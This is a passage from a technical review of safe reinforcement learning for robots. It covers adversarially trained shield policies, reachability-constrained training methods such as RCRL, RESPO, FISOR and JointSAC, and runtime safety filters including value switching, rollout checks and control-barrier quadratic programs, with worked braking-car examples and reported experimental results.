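In a further test, a shield overrode an unsafe main policy whenever the critic's value was negative. The team chose 395 starting states from which the learned controller could keep the car safe by itself, and the shield prevented failure in 94% of them. The other 6% failed because the shield overrode too late, since the controller alone would have kept the car safe. Overriding whenever the value fell below 0.05 removed these failures, and so did a check that simulated the controller against every disturbance within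 the bound.

### What MAGICS adds

Training two opponents together may never settle. Suppose the controller has one parameter a, the disturbance has one parameter w, and the safety score is

J(a,w) = a² + 2aw + w²/2

For any a, the most harmful disturbance is w = −2a, which gives a score of −a². The controller's best choice is therefore a = 0, where w is also 0. If both parameters follow their gradients with equal learning rates, they spiral away from this point. They converge to it if the disturbance's learning rate is more than twice the controller's and the steps are small.

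*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this effect. It treats training as a game in which the critic moves first, the controller second and the disturbance last. The disturbance's learning rate is a fixed multiple of the controller's. The critic's gradient includes an estimate of how the controller and disturbance would shift in response to a change in the critic, whereas an ordinary critic treats them as fixed while it updates.

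They prove that training then converges with probability 1 to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, the multiple is large enough and the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule. At such an equilibrium, small changes to the controller's parameters cannot improve its result against the disturbance's best nearby reply. The theorem does not give how close training must start or show that the critic is close to the true V, and a controller at a local equilibrium can still be unsafe.

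The first experiments used ordinary rewards instead of a safety value. In one, a controller had to swing up a pendulum and balance it while an opponent pushed back. Wang and colleagues tried their changes on two standard learning methods, A2C and SAC (the basis of ISAACS). The table shows how often each controller won against the disturbance trained with MAGICS:

| Controller training | A2C | SAC |
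|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Faster disturbance, ordinary critic | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| Equal learning rates, ordinary critic | 59.6% | 61.3% |

The faster disturbance alone made the controller worse than the plain baseline, so the gain came from combining it with the new critic update. With SAC, the gain over the baseline was only about five percentage points. In a simulated running task against the same kind of opponent, the SAC version scored 1,444 and the baseline scored 990. The new critic update makes each SAC training step use about 1.8 times as much computation, even with an approximation that avoids most of the extra work.

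Wang and colleagues then used MAGICS to train a shield policy with the safety value for a Unitree Go-2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, and compared it with a policy trained by ISAACS. Both policies were trained against simulated pulls of up to 50 N. When a person tugged at the real robot, the MAGICS policy kept it upright for the full 25 seconds, with forces peaking above 120 N. With the ISAACS policy, the robot fell at a lower peak force. The pulls differed between the two policies, and the paper gives no failure rate over repeated trials, so this is weak evidence that MAGICS is better in general.

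### Choosing the disturbance bound

The designer has to set the bound before training, and an error in either direction is costly. In the example of the car and the wall, let the disturbance weaken the brakes by up to w. A car at 10 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s² then needs 100/(2(5−w)) metres to stop:

| Assumed loss of braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 10 m |
| 1 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m |
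| 5 m/s² | no distance is enough |

If the bound is 1 and the road reduces braking by 2.5, a car 15 m from the wall has a positive safety value but will still crash. If the bound is 2.5 and the road is dry, the shield starts braking at twice the necessary distance. If the bound is 5, every moving car is classed as unable to avoid a crash, so the value no longer helps the shield decide when to act.

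### A weak adversary

Even with the right bound, the disturbance policy may fail to find the worst case. The controller then achieves margins that a stronger disturbance would prevent, so the learned value is too high and the shield overrides too late. A poorly trained controller has the opposite effect, because it achieves lower margins than it could, which makes the learned value too low and the shield too cautious.

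In the ISAACS experiments, the learned disturbance failed to expose 12% of the states from which the controller would fail in the true worst case. In the earlier pursuit game between two cars, the learned defender fell further short of the best play. Hsu and colleagues took 500 starting states from which the attacking car got past the learned defender, and tried tens of thousands of scripted manoeuvres for the defender from each. In 33% of these states, at least one manoeuvre stopped the attacker. The learned defender tended to chase the attacker immediately when blocking the way to the target would have worked better.

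One remedy is to lower the learned value deliberately. In *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) subtract a constant λ in every update and prove that this lowers the exact value by between λ and λ/(1−γ). In a game with six state variables, they drew 1,000 starting states from each learned reach-avoid set. The success rate was 85.4% without the penalty, 88.4% at λ = 0.01 and 91.3% at λ = 0.05, where the set had shrunk to 82.5% of its original size. Exact values would have produced no failures, so the penalty offset only part of the network's error. The opponent in these runs was again the learned disturbance, and a stronger one might have lowered all three rates.

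### Conditions that change after training

A fixed bound works poorly when conditions vary from place to place. A drone above a city may meet a light breeze at roof height and strong gusts between the buildings. Training a value function for each of several wind strengths and switching to the one that matches the latest measurement can still fail, because each is trained on the assumption that the wind limit will not change. A drone descending into a street may therefore detect the stronger wind only when it can no longer escape.

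Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, use the fact that a moving drone experiences a change in space as a change over time. They train a value function for disturbances whose bound grows steadily, with the growth rate as an extra input. In flight, the program estimates the current disturbance and how fast it is rising, then computes the time left until it reaches the assumed maximum. For example, a disturbance of 1 rising by 0.5 per second would reach a maximum of 4 in 6 seconds. The value measures whether the drone can return within that time to a refuge, such as the airspace above the rooftops, where it can stay safe even in the strongest wind.

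They simulated 50 flights through random wind fields, each with ten goals, and compared values of V computed on a grid with values from DeepReach. DeepReach trains a network to satisfy the differential equation for V. Unlike reinforcement learning, it needs a model of the system.

| Method | Flights with a safety violation | Mean closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Grid values, strongest wind assumed everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
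| Grid values, switching by measured wind | 96% | 1.09 |
| Grid values, growing disturbance | 2% | 0.78 |
| DeepReach, adjusting to measured wind | 90% | 1.19 |
| DeepReach, growing disturbance | 34% | 1.02 |

A shield that assumed the strongest wind everywhere prevented every violation, but the drone often never left its initial safe region. With the growing disturbance and values computed on a grid, the drone flew closest to its goals and almost always stayed safe. With learned values, it violated safety in a third of flights. Tonkens and colleagues attribute this largely to errors in the learned values, since many violations happened outside the windy areas.

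The method completed all five flights safely on small real drones, while switching between fixed bounds led to crashes in four of five. The disturbances in these flights were simulated by altering the position measurements. The method still requires a maximum for the disturbance and a reliable estimate of how fast it is changing.

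## Using the safety value as a constraint on the main policy

A shield policy ignores the task. The main policy has to complete it, and a constraint during training can steer the main policy away from dangerous ways of doing so. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the states, actions, transitions and rewards that reinforcement learning works with.) The constrained version adds a cost c(s), which is positive when the system violates a safety requirement and zero otherwise, and sets a budget for the expected total:

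maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t) ] ≤ budget

### What a cost budget permits

Suppose a delivery robot starts each episode at a random place in a building. From 1 in 100 of these places, its policy drives it down a staircase, which incurs a cost of 10. From the rest, it arrives without incident. Ignoring the discount, the expected cost is 0.1 per episode, so the policy meets a budget of 0.1. But it violates a requirement that the safety value stay non-negative, because the margin becomes negative on every run that ends on the stairs. A policy that scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 0.1, has the same expected cost, so the budget can't distinguish between the two.

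Learning programs usually enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ. They train the policy to maximise its return (the total discounted reward) minus λ times the cost. They raise λ while the cost exceeds the budget and lower it while the cost is below the budget.

Setting the budget to zero is a poor remedy, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. Costs are never negative, so a policy satisfies the constraint only if its expected cost is exactly zero. A neural network estimating that cost rarely outputs exactly zero, even for a safe policy, so many safe states look unsafe. The safety value is positive in some states and negative in others, so a small error changes whether a state is classified as safe only near the boundary. Zheng and colleagues also found that some budget-based methods incurred higher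 costs when given a smaller budget.

The cost can also come from the safety value, as in the slippery-road work of Jiang and colleagues, who used a feedback controller to adjust λ. The cost then reflects future danger, but the constraint still applies to an average.

### Constraining the policy's own safety value

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the budget with a separate constraint for each state. Their method, RCRL, uses the safety value of the policy in training, written V^π. This is the lowest margin that will occur if the system follows policy π from s onwards:

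V^π(s) = min{ g(s), V^π(s′) }, where s′ is the state that π leads to

The feasible set of π contains the states with V^π(s) ≥ 0. It is never larger than the maximal safe set and can be much smaller. When the car from the earlier example is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m from the wall, V is +5 m. For a policy that only brakes at half strength, V^π is −5 m, so the car will crash under this policy even though it could still stop in time.

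No policy can satisfy the constraint from a state outside the maximal safe set, so Yu and colleagues split the objective:

- From starting states inside the maximal safe set, maximise the return subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0.
- From starting states outside it, ignore the return and maximise V^π(s), which makes the worst violation as mild as possible.

If the starting states cover the whole maximal safe set, the feasible set of any policy that satisfies all the constraints is the maximal safe set. The constraints then exclude only behaviour that leads to failure.

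The maximal safe set is unknown in advance, and Yu and colleagues use the multiplier to handle this. There is one constraint per state, so the multiplier is a function λ(s), represented by a neural network. The policy is trained to maximise the return plus λ(s)V^π(s), averaged over states. λ(s) shrinks towards zero where V^π(s) is positive, so the objective there is mainly the return. It grows where V^π(s) is negative, and if failure is unavoidable from s, it keeps growing until it reaches a preset cap.

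Suppose failure is unavoidable and the policy can choose between a return of 100 with a worst margin of −2 and a return of 40 with a worst margin of −0.5. With a multiplier of λ = 10, the scores are 80 and 35, so the policy chooses the more severe crash. Above λ = 40, it chooses the milder one. A large multiplier thus produces the second half of the split objective without requiring anyone to label the state.

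RCRL trains four networks at once: a reward critic, a safety critic, the policy and the multiplier. The critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Each policy update therefore uses critics that are fairly accurate for the current policy, and the policy has time to correct violations before the multiplier adjusts to them. Yu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy if the step sizes shrink and the ratios between them tend to zero. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and they acknowledge that their practical versions depart from its conditions.

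"Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning" (RCRL) was first tested on a point moving along a line under bounded force, where the learned feasible set closely matched a grid solution. In the next test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitude band of 0.5 to 1.5 m. Averaged over five runs, RCRL ended with no violations and tracked the circle accurately inside the band. Policies trained with a cost budget or a fixed penalty got higher returns by leaving the band. A policy constrained by a control barrier function, which limited how fast the safety margin could shrink relative to its size, kept the quadrotor inside the band but mostly flew it horizontally. In navigation tasks with laser-like distance sensors, RCRL had the lowest violation rate, and its returns were comparable to or better than those of the other constrained methods.

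### Estimating whether a state can still be saved

RCRL assumes that each action has one definite outcome. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to environments with random outcomes. Its method, RESPO, estimates the probability that the system will ever violate the constraint. This probability is 1 if the current state violates it, and otherwise it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states. If an action is equally likely to lead to safety or failure, the estimate is 0.5, whereas the worst-margin critic in an earlier example averaged the same two outcomes to a positive number.

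Ganai and colleagues also object to using the worst margin as an objective for states outside the maximal safe set. A car, for example, can break a speed limit and then obey it again. Suppose one policy exceeds the limit by 1 m/s at the first step and by 0.8 m/s forever after, while another exceeds it by 1 m/s at the first step and then stays below it. Both have a safety value of −1, so RCRL ranks them equally. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of violations is about 80 for the first policy and 1 for the second. RESPO therefore uses this sum, C, to measure safety. For deterministic systems, Ganai and colleagues prove that a policy minimising C returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can, provided γ is close enough to 1.

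With R for the return and p for the estimated probability of violation, the policy maximises

(1−p)(R − λC) − pC

At p = 0 this is the ordinary trade-off between return and cost weighted by the multiplier, and at p = 1 only the cost matters. The estimate p is meant to describe the safest policy, but the program learns it from the steps of the policy in training. Its learning rate is therefore set lower than the policy's and higher than the multiplier's. When Ganai and colleagues made p learn faster, it described the current policy instead of the safest one. When they made it learn more slowly, the multiplier became too large before p was accurate. Both changes produced overcautious policies with low returns.

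The program also discounts p to make learning converge, but discounting again underestimates the risk. With γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a violation in 100 steps gets p = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the training objective still gives the return a weight of 0.63.

RESPO usually earned the highest return among the constrained methods in simulated navigation, flight and running tasks, with few violations. In one task with moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations. Two further comparisons tested the parts of the method separately. Using the probability estimate with the worst margin in place of C led to very many violations. When C was limited to zero without the probability estimate, there were few violations, but the return was close to zero. The estimate is therefore important for making a zero-cost constraint usable, because it keeps the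 penalty on cost from applying in full where violations are unavoidable.

### Learning the safe set before the policy

In both methods, the critics, the policy and the multiplier change in response to one another, so an error in one can spread to the rest. FISOR, a method by Zheng and colleagues that learns from a fixed set of recordings, avoids this loop by learning the safety value first, then the reward value, and finally the policy.

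With a fixed dataset, the best next action is hard to evaluate because the critic's estimate for an unrecorded action may be wildly wrong. FISOR uses only recorded actions and fits V(s) to their Q-values, weighting errors where Q is above V nine times as heavily as errors where Q is below V. If half the recorded actions from a state have Q = +1 and half have Q = −1, V is +0.8, which is close to the better actions' value but slightly cautious.

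The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each with its own weight. In states that are feasible according to the safety value, actions with negative Q get zero weight, and the weight of the others grows with their expected return. In infeasible states, the weight grows with the safety value. The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. It can represent separate good choices, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, whereas a simpler network may output their average, which leads into the obstacle. At run time, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the highest safety value.

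Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 simulated tasks and divided each cost by the permitted limit, so that a value below 1 counts as acceptable. CDT, one of the methods they compared it with, is a sequence model trained with a cost budget. The table gives averages for the three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | CDT reward | CDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and speed limits | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 4.31 |
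| Running and circling | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| Driving | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.45 |

FISOR was the only method with an acceptable cost in all 26 tasks. But its formal requirement is zero violations, and its average cost rounded to zero in only 7 tasks. Its highest cost, 0.89 in a task with a limit of 10, corresponds to about 9 units per episode. Without training for infeasible states, the cost in one navigation task rose from 0.33 to 5.46 because the policy had never learned to recover.

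*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) extended the diffusion policy to online training, where the policy collects its own data. Its method, SSM, trains the refinement steps to push an action in the direction that most increases the value given by one of the two critics. SSM replaces the multiplier with a switch between these critics. It uses the reward critic if the safety critic classes both the state and the action as safe, and the safety critic if the state is unsafe.

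The switch depends on the accuracy of the safety critic. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, using a threshold of ε instead of zero prevents the method from treating an unsafe state or action as safe. They do not establish a bound on this error, and their experiments use a threshold of zero.

They also retrained an off-policy version of RCRL (one that reuses older recordings), RESPO, and CAL, a method with an expected-cost budget of 25. In the two tasks below, a simulated robot earns reward for moving forwards, and the cost counts the steps on which it exceeds a speed limit. The figures are averages over five training runs:

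| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RCRL | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| SSM | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

As expected, CAL ended close to the 25 violations it allows. On HalfCheetah, two of RCRL's five runs exceeded the limit at almost every step, which its average doesn't show. A constraint meant to hold in every state therefore gives little protection if training fails to enforce it. RESPO was more consistent but used ten times as many training steps as the others.

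SSM did less well when the quadrotor had to track a path that repeatedly approached the edge of the permitted region. It had the lowest tracking error but classed the fewest starting states as safe. RESPO classed more starting states as safe, and a larger share of those states were actually safe.

### Capping the task value

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues combine the two objectives in a single value function in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). Leaving out the disturbance, their joint value J satisfies

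J(s,a) = (1−γ) min{ r(s,a), g(s) } + γ min{ r(s,a) + max over a′ of J(s′,a′), Q^π(s,a) }

Here π is the policy that always chooses the action with the highest J, and Q^π is the safety value of taking action a and following π afterwards. If the margin and the safety value are large enough, neither minimum has any effect, and the right-hand side becomes (1−γ)r + γ(r + max J) = r + γ max J, the usual equation for maximising reward. If the action leads to failure, Q^π is negative and caps J at a low value, however much reward the action would earn.

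Reward and margin have different units, so Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a constant K. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the return can reach 100. With K = 1,000, an action that ends 5 cm inside an obstacle has a scaled safety value of −50, and its J is at most about −49.5. But an action that clears the obstacle by 5 cm has a J of at most about +49.5, even if it would earn 100. Their theorem requires K to be at least 2,020 to remove this unwanted cap if the safety value never falls below 5 cm. If good policies come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite K is large enough.

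The equation is circular, because the policy depends on J, Q^π depends on the policy, and J depends on Q^π. A tiny change in J can change which action is best and make the safety value jump, so repeated updates of the whole system may fail to contract. The updates to J and Q^π are each contractions when the other is held fixed, so Rao and colleagues learn Q^π on a fast timescale and J on a slow one. The policy then barely changes while the safety critic adjusts to it.

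For finite tables, the method provably converges to the highest return available without leaving the maximal safe set. The proof assumes that K is large enough, that J comes close to a safe solution during training, and that the safety critic gives clearly negative values to actions that leave the set. It also requires the ratio of the slow learning rate to the fast one to tend to zero. In JointSAC, the neural-network version, the joint critic instead learned at half the rate of the safety critic.

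In an exact calculation for a point moving along a line, the joint policy achieved the best possible safe return from every state at K = 20,000. At K = 10,000 it fell short by 0.54 on average, more than the 0.45 lost by a policy trained without regard to safety and then corrected by an exact runtime filter. None of these policies violated the constraint.

Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC on 11 simulated tasks, mostly walking and running, against an adversary that pushed the robot's torso. They ran 1,500 test episodes per task. The table shows the average number of violations per episode in four tasks, with a runtime filter and two methods based on a zero cost budget (SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian) for comparison:

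| Task | JointSAC | Runtime filter | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, staying upright | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Hopper with speed limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.06 | 1.38 |
| HalfCheetah with speed limit | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 152.87 |
| Walker with speed limit | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.56 |

JointSAC's average number of violations per episode rounded to zero in 7 of the 11 tasks. Its worst average, 0.03, amounts to roughly 45 violations in 1,500 episodes. The runtime filter's average also rounded to zero in seven tasks, so JointSAC's clearer advantage was in reward. In the Hopper task without a speed limit, it earned 3,267, compared with 1,170 for the filtered policy. Rao and colleagues had to tune K for each task, choosing the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. They acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds when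 neural networks are used.

### Violations during training and at deployment

A constraint changes what the policy eventually learns, but it does not block any actions during training. Yu and colleagues report that RCRL causes more violations early in training than more cautious methods, because it explores the boundary of the safe set. The cost of SSM peaked within its first 100,000 steps. Rao and colleagues state that their safety result does not cover training, which would also need a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore. Each violation can cause damage on a real robot, whereas in a simulator it only wastes computing time.

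The constraint can't override a bad action after training. FISOR comes closest to doing so because it compares 16 candidate actions before acting, but it executes the best one even if all 16 are unsafe according to the critic. Changing the task also requires retraining the constrained policy, but it doesn't require a new shield.

Rao and colleagues reply that a separate filter acts only near the boundary of the safe set, so its interventions are abrupt and jittery when the main policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross it. A policy trained under a constraint can slow down earlier.

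A policy trained with this constraint may still operate at the boundary if the reward is highest there. In one demonstration, a cart balancing a pole earned reward for moving to the right within a limit of 0.8 m, and the trained policy moved the cart to the limit and kept it there. A runtime filter with a threshold above zero would keep overriding such a policy unless the training constraint included the same margin.

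## Filtering actions when the policy is evaluated or deployed

A runtime filter has one control step to evaluate the action a that the main policy proposes and, if a is unsafe, find a replacement. A controller that runs 30 times per second has 33 milliseconds for this, so the evaluation must be fast. The fastest filters rely on a learned safety value. Others simulate the consequences of the action or search for a similar action that is safer.

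### Value switching

In value switching, the rule already applied to the braking car, the shield policy takes over whenever Q(s,a) is below the threshold. While the robot is running, the switch needs only the critic and the shield policy, not a model or simulator, and each step requires about one evaluation of each network.

Some switches check the value of the current state, V(s), instead of the value of the proposed action, Q(s, a). With a threshold of zero, this check can intervene one step too late. At 10 m/s and 10.5 m from the wall, the car in the braking example has V = +0.5, so a check of the state lets it coast for another 0.1 s, after which V is −0.5. A check of the action would reject coasting, because Q for coasting is already −0.5.

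A value switch fails if the critic overestimates an action's value or if the shield policy can't achieve the margin the critic predicts. A higher threshold protects against moderate errors but causes more overrides.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains the critic with the standard Bellman equation and a special reward, rather than having it estimate the worst margin. Each safe step gives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher the farther the system is from the failure set. Entering the failure set at step t gives a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1−γ)). The factor γᵗ cancels the discount, so the penalty always outweighs all the reward the system could collect before failing. In theory, a state's value is therefore positive if the system can avoid failure from there and negative if it can't.

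The drawback is that the penalty grows with time. At γ = 0.99, it reaches about 15,000 after 500 steps, while the total reward from safe steps cannot exceed 100. Sue and colleagues therefore limit the length of training episodes.

The filter was tested on a simulated car that moved at constant speed and had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. Without the filter, the main policy avoided violations in 1.7% of episodes. With a threshold of 67.38, found by a parameter search, the filter prevented all violations. It was also tested with four main policies that it had not been trained alongside. Three of them, including one that acted at random, had no violations, and the fourth completed 98.8% of its episodes safely.

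The hardware test used a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats wires inside it. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical, but the simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15°. A threshold of 90 kept the real limb within its limit and made the filter very conservative. The threshold applies to a sum of rewards and does not correspond to any particular number of degrees, so the designer has to find it by trial. Sue and colleagues warn of deadlock when the task and safety conflict strongly.

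### Rollout checking

Instead of relying on a critic's estimate, a filter can simulate what would happen, which engineers call a rollout:

1. Start a simulator at the current state and apply the proposed action a for one step.
2. Let the shield policy control the simulated robot for up to H steps.
3. Accept a if the robot reaches a known safe state, such as standing still, without failing on the way. Otherwise execute the shield policy's action.

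In their review, Hsu and colleagues describe the basic version, called model predictive shielding. The filter accepts an action only after confirming that the shield policy can safely take over at the next step. If the next proposed action fails this check, the robot can still fall back on the shield policy, as confirmed one step earlier. With an accurate model and no disturbance, this guarantees safety even if the shield policy is far from optimal.

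If the braking car coasts at 10 m/s from 12 m before the wall, the check accepts two steps of 0.1 s, after which full braking would stop the car just at the wall, and rejects the third. The exact value switch makes the same decisions. But if the shield policy braked at only 2.5 m/s², the car would need 20 m to stop, and the filter would reject coasting from any distance below 21 m. A weak shield policy thus makes a rollout filter restrictive, and it makes a value switch dangerous if the critic overestimates what the policy can do.

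The simulation has to end in a known safe state, because a short simulation can end just before an unavoidable crash. Suppose the car is 8 m from the wall, coasts for 0.1 s and then brakes fully for 0.9 s. It is then 2.5 cm from the wall and still moving at 5.5 m/s. A one-second collision check would accept this unless it also required the car to have stopped.

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect with a four-legged robot. With a shorter simulation, a filter that required a safe final stance overrode the main policy more often but still prevented every failure. A filter that checked only for falls did worse at short horizons than the unfiltered main policy.

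A single simulation covers only one possible future, so the filter must account for disturbances separately. For ISAACS, Hsu and colleagues simulate one action from the main policy followed by the learned shield policy, then compute a region around the path that contains every state the disturbance could push the car into. They enlarge this region by the car's footprint and check whether it touches an obstacle. This covers all disturbances within the bound, but the region is larger than necessary. Nguyen and colleagues report that the resulting filter overrode the main policy five times as often as a filter with exact values.

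A gameplay filter instead simulates a single match between the shield policy and the adversary trained against it. One simulation is enough if the adversary finds the worst disturbance, because a shield policy that can withstand that disturbance can also withstand any weaker one. The learned adversary in the ISAACS experiments did not always find the worst disturbance.

Nguyen and colleagues built gameplay filters for two four-legged robots, using a standard physics simulator with 36 state variables. They trained against forces of up to 50 N and counted a run as a failure if any part other than a foot touched the ground. People then tugged at the real robots:

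- The Unitree Go2 stayed up in all five runs with pulls within the training bound. It fell in two of five runs with stronger pulls, both times at more than 100 N, and withstood one pull of 215 N.
- The Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 stayed up in seven of ten runs, compared with four of ten for a value switch. It also completed all ten runs over irregular ground, which the training had not included.

The filter needs a simulator that runs much faster than real time, because each decision takes up to H simulated steps. If a simulation takes longer than one control step, Nguyen and colleagues let the filter decide once every L steps. A simulation that starts at step 0 then determines which policy acts from step L to step 2L − 1. Each decision is based on a state that is L steps old when the decision takes effect, so a push during those steps affects only the next decision.

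### Rapid alternation between the policies

Value switches and rollout filters both replace the main policy's action completely, which can cause abrupt changes in action at the boundary of the safe set. Suppose a car drives alongside a wall while its main policy keeps steering towards it. At the boundary, the shield policy steers hard away. One step later the car is safe enough for the main policy to resume, and it steers towards the wall again. The steering command can jump between extremes at every control step.

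Hsu and colleagues call this alternation "chatter" and warn that it leads to erratic motion. The switching rule causes it, so it can occur even with an exact value function. Deciding only every L steps slows the alternation but leaves each change just as abrupt.

### Smooth filtering

A smooth filter changes the proposed action only as much as necessary and starts doing so before the system reaches the boundary. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

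minimise ‖a′ − a‖² over all actions a′, subject to V(s′) ≥ (1−α) V(s)

Here a is the action that the main policy proposes, a′ is the action that the robot executes, and s′ is the state that a′ leads to. The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the safety value that the system may lose in one step, so a value that starts positive can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative.

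With α = 0.1, the filter already rejects the first coasting step from 12 m. Coasting would reduce V from 2 to 1, and the condition requires at least 1.8. The closest action that satisfies it is to brake at about 4 m/s². The table compares the two filters when the main policy proposes coasting at every step:

| Time | V with the switch | Switch executes | V with the smooth filter | Smooth filter executes |
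|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 2.00 | Coasting | 2.00 | Braking at 3.98 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 1.00 | Coasting | 1.80 | Braking at 4.04 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 0.00 | Braking at 5 m/s² | 1.62 | Braking at 4.10 m/s² |
| 0.3 s | 0.00 | Braking at 5 m/s² | 1.46 | Braking at 4.15 m/s² |

The smooth filter brakes hard here only because the car starts so close to the wall. If the car approached from further away at 10 m/s, the filter would first act when the distance fell below 20 m, and at 19 m it would brake at only 0.5 m/s². The switch would not act until the distance fell below 11 m. Raising α makes the smooth filter behave more like the switch. With α = 0.5 it first acts below 12 m, and with α = 1 below 11 m.

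Like the discount factor, α applies per step. If the car chose its actions every 0.01 s, α = 0.1 would let it coast until 11 m, so a designer who changes the control frequency must also adjust α.

A function is a control barrier function if it is negative in the failure set and, from every state where it is non-negative, some action satisfies this condition. Engineers traditionally design these functions by hand. Hsu and colleagues note that there is no general method for doing so and that the resulting safe set is usually smaller than the maximal one.

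The safety value function V is itself a valid choice. If V(s) ≥ 0, the shield policy's action leads to a next state whose value is at least V(s), and therefore at least (1−α)V(s). The optimisation problem therefore has a solution at every state in the maximal safe set, and the next state is also in the set.

The condition contains the next state s′, so testing different actions would normally require a model. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, remove this requirement by using the critic:

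Q(s,a′) ≥ (1−α) V(s)

Inside the maximal safe set, the two conditions are equivalent. Q(s,a′) is the smaller of g(s) and V(s′), and g(s) is never below V(s), so only V(s′) can violate the condition. Outside the set, V(s) is negative and (1−α)V(s) is higher than the value of any available action, so the problem has no solution and the filter needs a fallback such as the shield policy.

This filter needs only a critic, but it has to evaluate many candidate actions per step. A neural network's Q can depend on the action in complicated ways, so the search may miss the closest permitted action. Critic errors also affect this filter in more states than they affect a value switch, which works correctly as long as the critic puts each action on the right side of the threshold. A smooth filter compares Q with V throughout the safe set, so an error far from any danger can make it change an action unnecessarily.

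Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever was smaller. In the main session, 29 people drove with the smooth filter, 29 with a value switch that used the same critic, and 25 without assistance. The smooth filter intervened more often than the switch (30.3% of the time compared with 19.7%), but it changed the driver's steering, throttle and brake commands less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305, where each command runs from −1 to 1). The car's motion was also less jerky, and drivers reported a stronger sense of control.

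The smooth filter greatly reduced failures compared with unassisted driving. It also led to fewer failures than the switching filter, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that smooth filtering is more comfortable for people, but not that it is safer than switching. Oh and colleagues did not train the critic against a hostile opponent, because a car that had to be safe from deliberate side-swipes could never overtake.

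### Quadratic-program filters

The optimisation is much easier if the safety value's rate of change is linear in the action, as it is for many robots because their motors apply forces or torques. The problem is then to minimise a squared distance under linear constraints. This is a quadratic program, and standard solvers find its exact optimum quickly.

For example, if the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at u m/s², V changes at −10 + 2u metres per second. In continuous time, the barrier condition requires this rate plus αV to be at least zero, where α is now a rate per second. With V = 2 and α = 1, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, which is almost exactly the first value in the table.

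*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns this program from recorded steps without a model of the system. One network estimates the safety value, and another estimates how each component of the action changes it. At every step, a solver uses these estimates to find the permitted action closest to the policy's. If no action satisfies the constraint, the filter applies the action that should raise the safety value fastest.

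For a point moving along a line, the learned values and derivatives closely matched the exact solution with time steps from 0.005 to 0.1 s. After training, Kim and Kim counted how often the program had no solution in a million calls. This never happened for the moving point or for two balancing tasks. It happened in 0.23% of calls for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose impacts with the ground break the method's assumption of smooth motion.

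Kim and Kim also compared the quadratic-program filter with a switching version that acted when the value fell below 0.2. Both filters protected a main policy while it learned to move a double pendulum or to hop. The quadratic program led to fewer failures and higher rewards, and Kim and Kim conclude that switching is unsuitable for such unstable systems. They tested only one switching threshold, so a different one might have narrowed the gap.

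### Smooth filters against an adversary

If a disturbance w also affects the system, the smooth filter's condition has to hold for the worst one:

min over w of Q(s,a′,w) ≥ (1−α) V(s)

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact safety value is a valid barrier function in this case too. The proof allows other limits on how fast the value may fall. This is difficult to use in practice because the filter would have to search for the worst disturbance separately for every action it evaluates.

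A trained disturbance policy replaces this search. It takes the action as an input and trains against controllers saved from many training runs, because ordinary adversarial training would teach it to attack only one controller, and the filter may choose actions that this controller never would. Checking an action takes one evaluation of the disturbance policy and one of the critic. With learned networks, the proof covers only disturbance policies similar to the learned one, provided that the learned one is the worst among them.

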